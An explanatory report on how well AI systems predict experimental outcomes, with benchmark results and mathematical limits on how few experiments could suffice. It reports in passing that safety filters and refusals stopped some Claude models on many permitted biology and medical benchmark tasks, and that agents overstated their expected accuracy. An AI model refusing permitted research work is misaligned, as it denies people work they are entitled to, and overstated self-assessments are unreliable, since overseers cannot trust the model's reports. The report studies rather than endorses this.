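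Models need less data when they can use regularities that hold across many cases. The same physical laws apply everywhere in the atmosphere, so data from a heatwave in Spain can help a model predict one in France. Evolution leaves similarly useful regularities in the sequences of related proteins. *MIRAGE* ran Boltz-2 on the same 100 proteins with and without these sequences. With them, its success rate at placing ligands on proteins from new families rose from 2% to 46%, while its success rate on familiar proteins stayed at 66%. Nothing else about the model changed, so the sequences caused the improvement. Biologists have not found an equally powerful regularity for gene interactions, and adding the genes' separate effects already captures most of the simple pattern.

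How much a new case differs from the training data also matters, but this can be hard to measure. A record temperature in one city may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so training data from the whole world may include similar conditions. Developers often treat a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches any in the training data, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that such proteins can still have the same pocket as a training protein and hold a ligand in the same way. A test based on sequence alone can therefore make a model seem better at new problems than it is.

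A model's confidence gives some warning of unfamiliar cases. In Kim and colleagues' test, AlphaFold3 gave a correct prediction a higher confidence than an incorrect one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Confidence scores can therefore help a chemist decide which predictions to test first, but they are not reliable enough to replace the tests.

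## Can AI systems predict the results of experiments they have not seen?

AI systems can often predict the results of unfamiliar experiments better than chance, but rarely well enough to replace the experiments. Most kinds of experiment have no archive of past measurements like the one used to train AlphaFold2, so a system has to rely on published papers, general knowledge and calculation. Researchers have tested language models' predictions in chemistry, biology, physics and AI research.

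### How often are the predictions right?

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They used only papers published after March 2025, after the models' training data ended, and turned off web search so the models could not look up the results. Each question described the set-up and what the scientists measured, then asked what happened. About 40% were multiple choice, 32% asked for a written answer, and 28% asked for a number, which had to fall within a range that experts considered close enough.

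The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, who answered questions in their own subfields, got about 20% right. The multiple-choice questions had three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and failed all the others would score 10% to 13%. The weakest model scored barely above that range, and the strongest scored roughly twice as high as guessing would.

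Sehwag and colleagues wanted questions hard enough to distinguish between the models, not experiments with obvious results, so these scores don't measure how predictable experiments are in general. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which their developers have since replaced.

Some of the models' errors came from failing to use information they already had. When the researchers added relevant facts from earlier papers to each question, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Every model had already answered correctly about more than 70% of these facts when asked directly. Yet most models did worse when the researchers left those facts out and supplied only the rest. When the models wrote their own background notes instead, accuracy usually fell, so they seem to have had trouble identifying the relevant facts.

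### Ranking experiments by their results

A chemist choosing between ten solvents may only need to know which will give the highest yields, not the exact yields. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of prediction in *Science Prediction Universe*. They point out that SciPredict and earlier tests such as BrainBench mostly asked for a single answer without tools, which measures what a model already knows but not what it can find out. They therefore tested agents, which are language models that can search the web, install software and run calculations. An agent had up to eight hours to rank a set of experiments from lowest to highest measured result. It could read related papers, but the rules barred it from using the source study or results from the same type of experiment.

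The score for each ranking is its **rank correlation** with the measured order. If there are n experiments without ties, and d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Suppose an agent ranks five solvents by yield, with 1 as the lowest:

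| Solvent | Predicted rank | Measured rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The agent put six of the ten possible pairs in the right order, and the solvent it expected to be best came second. But a random order of five solvents would score at least 0.5 about 22% of the time, so one small task is weak evidence of skill. For each task, Tu and colleagues therefore calculated a threshold that random rankings exceed only 5% of the time.

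Researchers tested 13 agents, each a combination of a model and its settings, on 100 tasks from 85 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Average scores, adjusted for which tasks each agent completed, ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. The agents beat the chance threshold on 34% to 52% of their tasks. The typical run put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random rankings.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 0.478, but on only 44 of the 100 tasks. A safety filter for biological risk stopped it on the other 56, including every medical task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed only 30. The remaining agents did about as well on the tasks the filter removed as on the others, so the missing runs probably did not inflate Opus 5.5's score by much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431 on all 100 tasks, which is too close to 0.478 to show that either model is better.

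The choice of tasks also affects these averages. Tu and colleagues picked 71 of the 100 tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in pilot runs, and this could have put Astra at a disadvantage. They also avoided experiments in which the result simply rose or fell with one condition, because an agent could rank those by extending the trend. An ordinary set of experiments would contain more of these easy cases, so agents might score higher on it.

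Memory could have raised the scores instead. In 42% of the scored runs, the agent disclosed in its report that it remembered some relevant results, but these runs did not score detectably higher than the others.

Extra computing made no detectable difference. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra ran for 4.8 times as long as at medium effort, and each run cost about $66 instead of $10. Its average score was 0.022 lower, and the 95% interval rules out a gain of more than 0.031. Agents often spent their time calculating quantities that were easy to compute but did not determine the result. They changed their first complete ranking in 317 runs, and on average these changes neither helped nor hurt.

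### Experiments that nobody has published

Agents can't remember or look up results that nobody has released. Tu and colleagues made another 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory experiments and chose them without using any model's scores. Twelve of the 13 agents ranked these experiments better than chance. The exception, Fable 5.1, completed only two tasks because of safety refusals. Among the agents that completed at least 11 tasks, average scores ranged from 0.206 to 0.405. This is good evidence that the agents can predict some results without having seen them.

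The agents' success depended heavily on what they had to predict. Two of the tasks concerned battery electrolytes made by dissolving the same lithium salt in different solvents. All 13 agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking the solutions by how well each conducts electricity, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages each can withstand before it starts to react.

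A likely reason is that conductivity depends largely on properties such as a solvent's viscosity, which chemists have measured for most common solvents. The measured voltage range also depends on reactions at the electrode's surface and on how the experimenter decides at what voltage a reaction begins. Reading more about the solvents themselves would not provide those details.

In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested language models on unpublished results from the automated laboratory of their company, Onepot AI. They asked the models whether each reaction would produce the intended molecule, using 80 reactions from each of eight common classes. Half of the reactions had worked, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 65%, and most models from companies other than Anthropic scored between 50% and 56%.

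The researchers also trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, on the laboratory's own reactions, including ones that failed. With the advantage of this training, it averaged 76% and beat every language model in seven of the eight classes. Most of the language models not made by Anthropic predicted success too often, perhaps because chemists publish successes much more often than failures.

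In a second test, each question described one reaction with two catalysts, only one of which had worked. No model picked the right catalyst significantly more often than chance. With only 95 pairs, the margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish a model that was right 55% of the time from one that guessed. More reasoning did not help in the test of eight reaction classes either, where Opus 5 averaged 65% at its lowest effort setting and 62% at its highest.

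The laboratory's data are private, which keeps the answers out of the models' training but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

A system that is right 20% of the time could still spare researchers many experiments if they knew which predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts answered about 5% of questions correctly at the lowest rating and about 80% at the highest. Because they were right 20% of the time overall, at most about a fifth of the questions can have received the highest rating. The 80% figure therefore comes from fairly few answers, and checking calibration precisely takes hundreds.

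The models also rated the questions, but they were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no more informative. However, their accuracy rose with the experts' ratings, so an expert could help decide which of a model's predictions to rely on.

Tu and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models. In 63 reports, the agent stated the rank correlation it expected. These estimates were too high by 0.20 on average and almost unrelated to the actual scores. Agents often checked a ranking by slightly changing the weights in their own calculation and seeing whether the order stayed the same. This tests whether the calculation is stable, but not whether it measures anything that affects the result.

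Asking a second model is not a reliable check either. The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements, so the agents often made the same mistakes. For example, many assumed that results would rise or fall steadily with temperature, concentration or some other numerical condition. In experiments where such a condition varied, a quarter of the agents' rankings followed it almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. This assumption probably causes less trouble in ordinary research, because Tu and colleagues deliberately avoided experiments in which it would be right.

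### What happens without experiments?

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) compared agents that could request experiments with agents that could not. Each of its 52 problems, built from a real laboratory's records, gives the agent the notes, data and provisional conclusions that the laboratory had at a certain point. The agent then requests experiments within a budget and writes a report, which a judging model compares with what the laboratory later found.

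The agent runs no physical trials. A second AI system answers its requests with recorded results, or with estimates for conditions close to the recorded ones. About three-quarters of the readings came from a laboratory's records or from programs fitted to its data.

Wan and Zhu tested two models, Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash, with an experiment budget of zero on the 33 problems in which the agent's starting materials lacked the decisive data. Neither model solved any. With the normal budget, DeepSeek-flash solved 6, and 28 were solved by at least one agent in the study. Because the 28 combines the successes of many agents, the change from 0 to 6 is the fairer measure of what experiments added for a single model.

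Despite this result, AI systems can sometimes solve such problems without experiments. Wan and Zhu picked problems with missing data, and part of the score required evidence gathered during the attempt, so an agent that guessed the right answer could still fail. In a more direct test, they described all 52 problems to Opus 5.5 and asked for the most likely answer, without giving it tools or the laboratory's data. It worked out the full answer to two and part of the answer to many others.

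Wan and Zhu also changed the hidden cause in 11 problems while keeping the agent's starting materials the same. They could tell which cause the agent's conclusion matched in 10 of these problems, and in 8 it matched the new one. The starting materials fitted both causes, so the agent could not have identified the correct one by reasoning from them alone.

In one of the 52 problems, a laboratory measuring sugar in oysters got readings about 30% too low for a reason that no published paper about oysters could have revealed. One step required someone to transfer one microlitre of liquid, and only about 70% of the sample was delivered.

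Opus 5.5 sometimes failed even when it could run experiments. In the oyster problem, it suspected the pipettes, but it tested them with water and never checked the one-microlitre transfer. Wan and Zhu classified 16 of its failures and traced 12 to poor decisions about experiments, most often accepting an explanation without running a test that could have ruled it out. Only 8 of its 21 failed runs used at least 90% of the budget, and doubling the budget led to success in only two.

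### Predicting computer experiments

Experiments on AI models run entirely on computers, so researchers can collect large numbers of comparable results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, assembled 2,653 records, which together had used about 172,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each record describes a change to how a model is trained or run, such as a different learning rate, and the measured effect. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the effects of changes it had not seen, with and without earlier records from the same project:

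| Type of experiment | Earlier records supplied | Rank correlation without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Improving a small model at mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Improving a model at programming with reinforcement learning | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a finished model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

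The average rose from 0.506 to 0.774. Records from other projects also helped, but less. In a separate test on five pretraining projects, they raised the average from 0.628 to 0.729.

For the small language model, the researchers also compared supplying records with using a better model or more reasoning. The worst of 13 language models with records had a higher rank correlation (0.638) than the best without them (0.621). Raising one model's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while supplying records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.892. This comparison covers only one project, so records may matter less elsewhere.

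General knowledge still made a difference. Two standard statistical methods that used the same records made worse predictions than Opus 5 in all five types of experiment. In another case, one of these methods used records from other projects to predict that a variant of Muon, an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, would improve results. The variant made them worse because the project already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse they would be, without using any records.

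Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on Onepot AI's reactions. The language models tested there did not have the laboratory's records, and the statistical formula had little general knowledge, so a language model given those records might predict better than either.

Accurate predictions also help people choose what to test. Wang, Liu and colleagues had Opus 5 select three of 16 proposed changes to try. When it had records from the same project, the difference in gain between the best change it selected and the best of all 16 was 58% smaller on average.

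*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments when they can see each result before choosing the next. On eight AI research problems, the model being tested proposed the experiments, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported what happened. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, took the best human attempt at each problem, and divided the computing time it needed to reach a given score by the computing time the model needed.

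Opus 5.5 had the highest ratio, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the experts did. Among leading models, the ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The problems had quick feedback and results that were easy to check, which many laboratory experiments lack.

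### Is the problem poor judgement or missing information?

If poor judgement is the main problem, better models will need fewer experiments even if nobody collects new data. Several results point to poor judgement. The models in *SciPredict* failed to use facts they had already learned, and the best agents in *Science Prediction Universe* clearly outscored the worst, although all had the same access to the web. On 46 of its 100 public tasks, at least one agent scored above 0.5 while another scored below zero. Scores varied much less between repeated runs of the same agent, so the differences between agents were mostly consistent.

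But an agent can be consistent without having a good reason for its ranking. One agent may always assume that yields rise with temperature and another that they fall, and on any given task one of them may be right by luck. With 13 agents, a few high scores on each task are not surprising.

The other explanation is that the literature doesn't contain the information needed. Tu and colleagues' agents could search the web for hours and still did poorly on many tasks, and Onepot AI's own data were more useful than the general knowledge of any language model tested. No paper described the oyster laboratory's faulty transfer. Extra computing didn't help, which also fits this explanation, but this is weaker evidence because an agent with poor judgement would also waste extra time on irrelevant calculations.

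Both explanations are probably right, but for different experiments. Agents already predict almost perfectly when the relevant properties are well documented, as with the conductivity of electrolytes. If the result depends on a fault in one laboratory, a system still needs to run a test, although better judgement can help it choose the right one sooner. In TasteVal, where models could run experiments and learn from them, the best models improved quickly.

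Many experiments fall between these extremes because someone has already measured something relevant but not published it. Laboratories could improve predictions of those experiments without running new ones by sharing their records, including those of failed experiments. It is uncertain how much this would help with physical experiments, because the strongest evidence comes from computer experiments, where the conditions are easy to record completely.

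The most informative test would ask weaker and stronger models to predict the results of the same unpublished experiments, with and without the laboratory's earlier records. Tu and colleagues' 16 unpublished tasks are a start, but they are too few to show that any of the 13 agents tested is better than another.

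## What is the smallest number of experiments that could suffice?

A system that has to find the right answer among a million equally likely ones needs at least 20 yes-or-no experiments, however intelligent it is. Mathematicians have proved similar limits for finding causes, mapping how a result depends on many conditions, learning by trial and error, and predicting chaotic systems. Each limit depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real problems. Some limits are far below the number of experiments that current systems use, and others are far above it.

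### Narrowing down a list

Suppose a chemist has a million samples and knows that exactly one is contaminated. She can mix any number of samples and test the mixture for the contaminant. Her best strategy is to test a mixture of half the samples, which leaves 500,000 candidates whatever the result, then test half of those, and so on. After 20 tests she has one candidate left. No strategy can guarantee an answer in 19 tests, because 19 yes-or-no results can form only 524,288 patterns. At least two samples would share a pattern, so she could not tell them apart.

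A result that is equally likely to be yes or no carries one **bit** of information. Identifying the correct one of n equally likely answers takes log₂(n) bits, or about 19.9 bits when n is one million.

The limit of 20 assumes that some available experiment can split the remaining candidates in half. If the chemist could test only one sample at a time, she would need about 500,000 tests on average, and better reasoning would not help.

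Errors raise the number. If each result has an independent probability p of being wrong, it carries only

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

For p = 0.1, H is 0.47, so each result carries 0.53 bits. The chemist therefore needs about 19.9 / 0.53, or 38 tests on average. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) reports that this number is necessary and sufficient for long lists, apart from smaller terms.

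High confidence costs surprisingly little extra. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, study cases such as a million possible temperatures in order, where each test shows whether the right one is higher, lower or the one tested. Their strategy keeps a probability for every candidate and updates all of them after each result. If δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong final answer, it needs at most this many tests on average:

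(log₂(n) + log₂(1/δ) + 1) / (1 − H(p))

With a million candidates and 10% errors, that is about 48 tests for 95% confidence and 58 for 99.9%.

A simpler method is to run each of the 20 tests several times and take the majority result. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, calculates that three runs reduce a 10% error rate to about 3%. But all 20 majority results have to be right, and a 95% chance of that takes seven runs of each test, or 140 in total. Choosing experiments well therefore saves about two-thirds of the tests in this case. Neither method works if the errors are systematic.

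### Richer measurements and prior knowledge

Many measurements have more than two possible outcomes. In one puzzle, one of twelve balls is slightly heavier or lighter than the rest, which makes 24 possibilities. Telling them apart would take at least five yes-or-no tests. A balance can tip left, tip right or stay level, so three weighings have 27 possible combinations of outcomes, and three weighings are enough to solve the puzzle.

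A spectrum with 1,000 channels, each readable at 16 levels, could carry up to 4,000 bits. One spectrum could be enough to identify the right hypothesis among a million, provided that each hypothesis predicts a different spectrum. Claims that a system could learn physics from a few video frames of a falling apple, which the next section examines, also depend on a few measurements carrying many bits. Real measurements carry much less useful information than their maximum, because neighbouring channels or pixels largely repeat one another and much of the detail is irrelevant.

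Prior knowledge makes some answers more likely than others before any experiment. The average information needed then falls from log₂(n) to the **entropy** of the probabilities:

entropy = Σ μ log₂(1/μ)

Here μ is the probability of each answer. Suppose that, based on the literature, ten of the million answers have a combined probability of 99%. The entropy is then 3.6 bits, so a system could find the answer with about four error-free yes-or-no experiments on average.

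Overconfidence adds fewer experiments than one might expect. A strategy designed for these probabilities takes 4 experiments when one of the ten favourites is right and 27 when none is. Even if the favourites included the right answer only half the time, instead of 99% of the time, the strategy would average about 16 experiments, still fewer than 20. But if the system had given the right answer a probability of exactly zero, no number of experiments would lead it to that answer.

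### Finding causes

Some causal questions stay open however many observations a system collects. Suppose a biologist records the activity of genes A, B and C in millions of cells. All three tend to rise and fall together, but among cells with the same activity of B, A and C are unrelated. Three explanations fit:

- A affects B, and B affects C.
- C affects B, and B affects A.
- B affects both A and C.

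All three explanations predict the same pattern, so observing more cells won't distinguish them, but one intervention will. If the biologist sets B's activity at random, only C responds under the first explanation, only A under the second, and both under the third. Prior knowledge can sometimes replace the intervention. If she already knows that A acts before B and B before C, only the first explanation is possible.

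*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to identify every direct cause among N variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are needed in the worst case. If each can randomise any number of variables independently, ⌊log₂(N)⌋ + 1 are enough.

With eight variables, this method needs four experiments instead of seven. The researcher labels the variables with the binary numbers 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable but not the other. That experiment shows whether the randomised variable directly affects the other. The fourth experiment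 changes nothing and shows which pairs have any direct link, which settles the remaining directions.

The reduction in experiments grows quickly with N. For the 19,264 genes in the leukaemia dataset from the section on scientific prediction models, the formula gives 15 experiments instead of 19,263.

Biologists could not do this with 15 experiments. Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes and no feedback loops, but genes often regulate one another in loops. They also assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are related, which would take unlimited data. Detecting a single correlation of 0.1 by the usual statistical standards takes about 780 cells, and these genes form about 186 million pairs. Each of the 15 experiments is therefore a large study containing many trials.

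The scheme also requires changing thousands of genes at once. If an experiment can randomise at most k variables, Eberhardt and colleagues show that the worst case takes

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂(k)

For 100 genes at a time, that is about 830 experiments.

### Mapping how a result depends on many conditions

Now suppose the chemist wants to predict a reaction's yield to within 5 percentage points at every combination of conditions. She puts each condition on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes only that the yield changes gradually, by no more than 5 points when no condition changes by more than 0.05.

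With one condition, ten evenly spaced experiments are enough, because every setting is within 0.05 of one of them. Krieg and Ullrich (2026) use a similar introductory example in *Approximation of Functions*. Two conditions require a 10 by 10 grid, or 100 experiments. Six conditions require a million experiments, and twenty require 10²⁰.

A better algorithm can't avoid this growth. With fewer experiments, some combination of conditions is more than 0.05 away from all of them. Suppose every experiment gives a yield of 50%. The yield at that combination could be slightly above 55% or slightly below 45% and still fit all the results, so any prediction could be wrong by more than 5 points. Using earlier results to choose each experiment doesn't help either, because identical results don't show where to look next.

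Mathematicians call this growth the **curse of dimensionality**. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) emphasises that it applies equally to deep neural networks and every other method of approximation. For d conditions and a permitted error ε, the number of experiments grows roughly as

(1/ε)^(d/r)

where r measures how smooth the function is. With six conditions and ε = 0.1, raising r from 1 to 2 reduces the number from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring constant factors. But smoothness alone does not always remove the problem. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) cites a proof by Novak and Woźniakowski that even for a class of infinitely smooth functions, a guarantee better than a guess made without data takes at least 2^(d/2) measurements. For 40 variables, that is about a million.

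The number of experiments need not grow exponentially with the number of conditions if only a few conditions matter. Suppose each of 100 conditions has ten possible settings, but only three conditions affect the yield. There are 161,700 possible sets of three, so finding the right one takes at least 17.3 bits of information. Mapping the yield over those three conditions then takes 1,000 experiments, whereas a full grid over all 100 would take 10¹⁰⁰.

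A process also takes fewer experiments to map if it has separate stages. Suppose six conditions affect the yield only through two intermediate quantities, each of which depends on three of the conditions. A chemist who can measure and control the intermediates could map each one with about 1,000 experiments and their combined effect with 100, for a total of about 2,100 instead of a million.

Proteins are good evidence that real problems can have a lot of structure. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, yet AlphaFold2 learned to predict many protein shapes from about 132,000 measured ones and a large archive of sequences. However, a system that relies on structure must use the kind the problem actually has. If it includes only three conditions when a fourth also matters, its predictions can fail when the fourth changes.

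### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a standard lower bound on the number of attempts is of the order of

S × A × H³ / ε²

Here S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions available in each, and H is the number of steps in an attempt. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and ε is how far the learned policy's total reward may fall short of the best possible.

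In the formula, S × A is roughly the number of attempts needed to try each action in each situation, since an attempt tests only one action per step. Outcomes are partly random, so the learner has to repeat the tests. Longer tasks need more repeats because small mistakes at each step add up, and halving the permitted error requires four times as many.

For a task with 100 situations, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.5, the lower bound is 1.6 million attempts. This figure omits a constant factor, so it shows how the number grows but doesn't predict the total for a particular task. *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (2020) proves that for every algorithm, some environment requires on the order of this many attempts. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that matches the bound apart from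 logarithmic factors, so the worst case can hardly be improved.

In that worst case, what happens in one situation provides no information about the others. Robots could not learn from cameras in such a world, because even an image of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Real robots can learn because similar images usually require similar movements. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes guarantees for environments where rewards and changes of situation depend linearly on d known features. The number of attempts then grows as d³H⁴/ε², regardless of the number of situations.

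What recordings cover also limits what a system can learn from them. Steier notes that if they never show what happens in the situations a good policy would reach, even unlimited recordings won't let a system reliably improve on the recorded behavior without further assumptions.

### Predicting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. If errors grow at a rate λ, a forecast stays within a given tolerance for a time

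t = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/λ, or 6.9/λ.

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, uses pinball as an example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks, so λ is ln(5), or 1.6 per bounce. If a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 millimetres, the uncertainty reaches the width of a 2.5-centimetre disk after about three bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about four bounces. Even with an initial uncertainty the size of an atom, the forecast lasts only about 12 bounces.

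*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), a post for AI Impacts, argues that chaos limits what even a system with unlimited computing power can predict. No instrument is perfectly precise, and quantum uncertainty would remain even if one were. Heninger and Johnson accept that a system may still predict the statistics of a chaotic process, as climate scientists do when they can't forecast the weather on a particular day, but note that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate.

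Critics accept the mathematics but deny that it usefully limits what a system can achieve. In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a companion post, one commenter points out that expert players do very well without long forecasts. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, even though its free motion is chaotic. It also argues that if chaos prevented useful planning, humans could not plan either.

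A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replies that control lasts only as long as someone keeps intervening. In the pinball example, if uncertainty grows fivefold per bounce, a player needs at least log₂(5), or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce to stop it from growing. A very rough measurement at each bounce can provide that much, so control can replace one impossibly precise measurement with many rough ones.

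The critics are right about pinball and other systems that allow frequent correction, such as walking robots. Heninger and Johnson's argument applies better to a plan that has to work weeks later without further contact. AI Impacts itself says that chaos rules out elaborate long-range plans, but that many people's worry about AI does not depend on such plans being possible. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the existence of limits on prediction does not show that humans have nearly reached them.

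### How close present systems are to these limits

| Limit | Theoretical figure | What present systems use |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 30 yes-or-no results to choose one of a billion recipes | PoLARIS ran 120 experiments and measured brightness in each |
| Causes | 15 large studies for 19,264 genes, under ideal assumptions | A standard screen makes 1,092 genetic changes |
| Mapping | 10¹⁰ experiments for ten conditions | The Liverpool robot ran 688 to find good mixtures, without mapping the rest |
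| Trial and error | More than 10³⁰ attempts if every 100-pixel image were unrelated to the others | 350 attempts, including demonstrations, for 76% success at putting a pen in a holder |
| Chaos | About two weeks for weather | Useful forecasts for up to about ten days |

The minimum set by information theory is far below the number of experiments current systems use. If each PoLARIS measurement could distinguish eight levels of brightness, it would carry up to 3 bits, and identifying one recipe among a billion would take at least 10 experiments. The gap is even larger in robotics. Lei and colleagues' robots made an average of 975 practice attempts per task, and the record of which attempts succeeded could in principle distinguish about 10²⁹³ policies.

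It may be impossible to close much of the gap between PoLARIS's 120 experiments and the minimum of 10. Testing one recipe mostly provides information about similar recipes, and there may be no experiment that rules out half of a billion recipes at once. PoLARIS also didn't have to prove that it had found the best recipe, so the two numbers measure slightly different things.

The limits for mapping and for trial and error are high because they cover the hardest problems that fit their assumptions. Laboratories and robots already succeed with far fewer trials, so the problems they work on must have a lot of structure. The limits can't show how many trials a particular real problem needs, because that depends on how much structure the problem has and how much of it the system can recognise. Researchers have to find that number by experiment.

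Weather forecasting is much closer to its limit. If forecasts are useful up to about ten days ahead and chaos makes them useless beyond two weeks, even a perfect forecaster would gain only about four days.

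## Could a far more intelligent system learn the same from much less data?

A far more intelligent system could probably think of the right explanation from much less data than people need. It is less clear whether it would know the explanation was right or have the particular facts needed to use it. People who debate this question often treat all three as a single ability.

### Yudkowsky's falling apple

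In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued that intelligence can replace a great deal of observation. In the story, people with Einstein's talent are common, and the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. After seven weeks people have 4.2 million bits, which form a grid. After years of work, two main theories remain. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern in which each cell changes by a fixed rule.

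A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are decisive evidence against the automaton theories. The third grid requires a major revision of the physics, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. Even these fictional geniuses need new data to choose between theories, but a few pictures are enough.

Yudkowsky then writes that, in the real world, an ideal reasoner watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps less favored than Newton's mechanics. A summary reposted on the discussion site LessWrong, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the more modest claim that a huge team of experts could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

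Yudkowsky's standard of ideal reasoning is **Solomonoff induction**. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. Each extra bit of length halves that probability. Observations then change the odds between two theories by Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | Newton)

Suppose general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, so its starting odds relative to Newton's theory are about one to a million. If both theories predict the same three frames, the fraction on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. General relativity can therefore be "under consideration" although the frames provide no evidence for it over Newton's theory. An ideal reasoner of this kind already considers it before seeing the first frame, and the frames only rule out theories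 that predict something else.

No real computer could run Solomonoff induction, because it would take infinite computing power. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its observations efficiently. But he claims that people are so far from the limit of efficiency that its existence gives them little reassurance.

### What three frames can show

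titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied in 2023. He took the passage to mean that the system would rank Newton's law of gravitation near the top of its list and give general relativity a decent probability. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, as titotal partly acknowledges, so some of the disagreement is about wording. But his calculations also show what footage of an apple can and cannot reveal.

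Three frames are enough for a rough measurement of acceleration. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the apple's positions and Δt is the time between frames, then

acceleration = (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃) / Δt²

At 30 frames per second, a falling apple drops about 11 millimetres farther between each pair of frames than between the previous pair. If the webcam locates the apple with a typical error of half a millimetre, the error in this difference, calculated from three frames, is √6 × 0.5, or about 1.2 millimetres, so the measurement is good to about 11%. However, some constant acceleration will fit any three positions, so the system needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

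It is much harder to find out what causes the acceleration. Several explanations predict almost the same fall:

| Explanation | Strength of gravity one metre higher |
|---|---|
| A constant downward pull | No change |
| The camera is in an accelerating spaceship | Practically no change |
| Attraction that falls with the square of distance (Newton) | Weaker by 1 part in 3.2 million |
| Attraction that falls with the cube of distance | Weaker by 1 part in 2.1 million |
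| General relativity | Almost exactly as in Newton's theory |

A measurement with an error of 11% can't distinguish any of these. Telling the square from the cube by averaging would take hundreds of billions of similar clips, and averaging would not remove steady effects such as a draught. General relativity's corrections to Newton near the Earth's surface are smaller still, around one part in a billion.

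The apples' pull on each other is also too weak to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart in empty space would each move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, or about a millionth of a pixel if a pixel covers a millimetre. (titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect his conclusion.) Newton's theory also requires an unseen object, the Earth, about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture, so a reasoner that prefers simple explanations would probably rank the theory below a constant downward pull.

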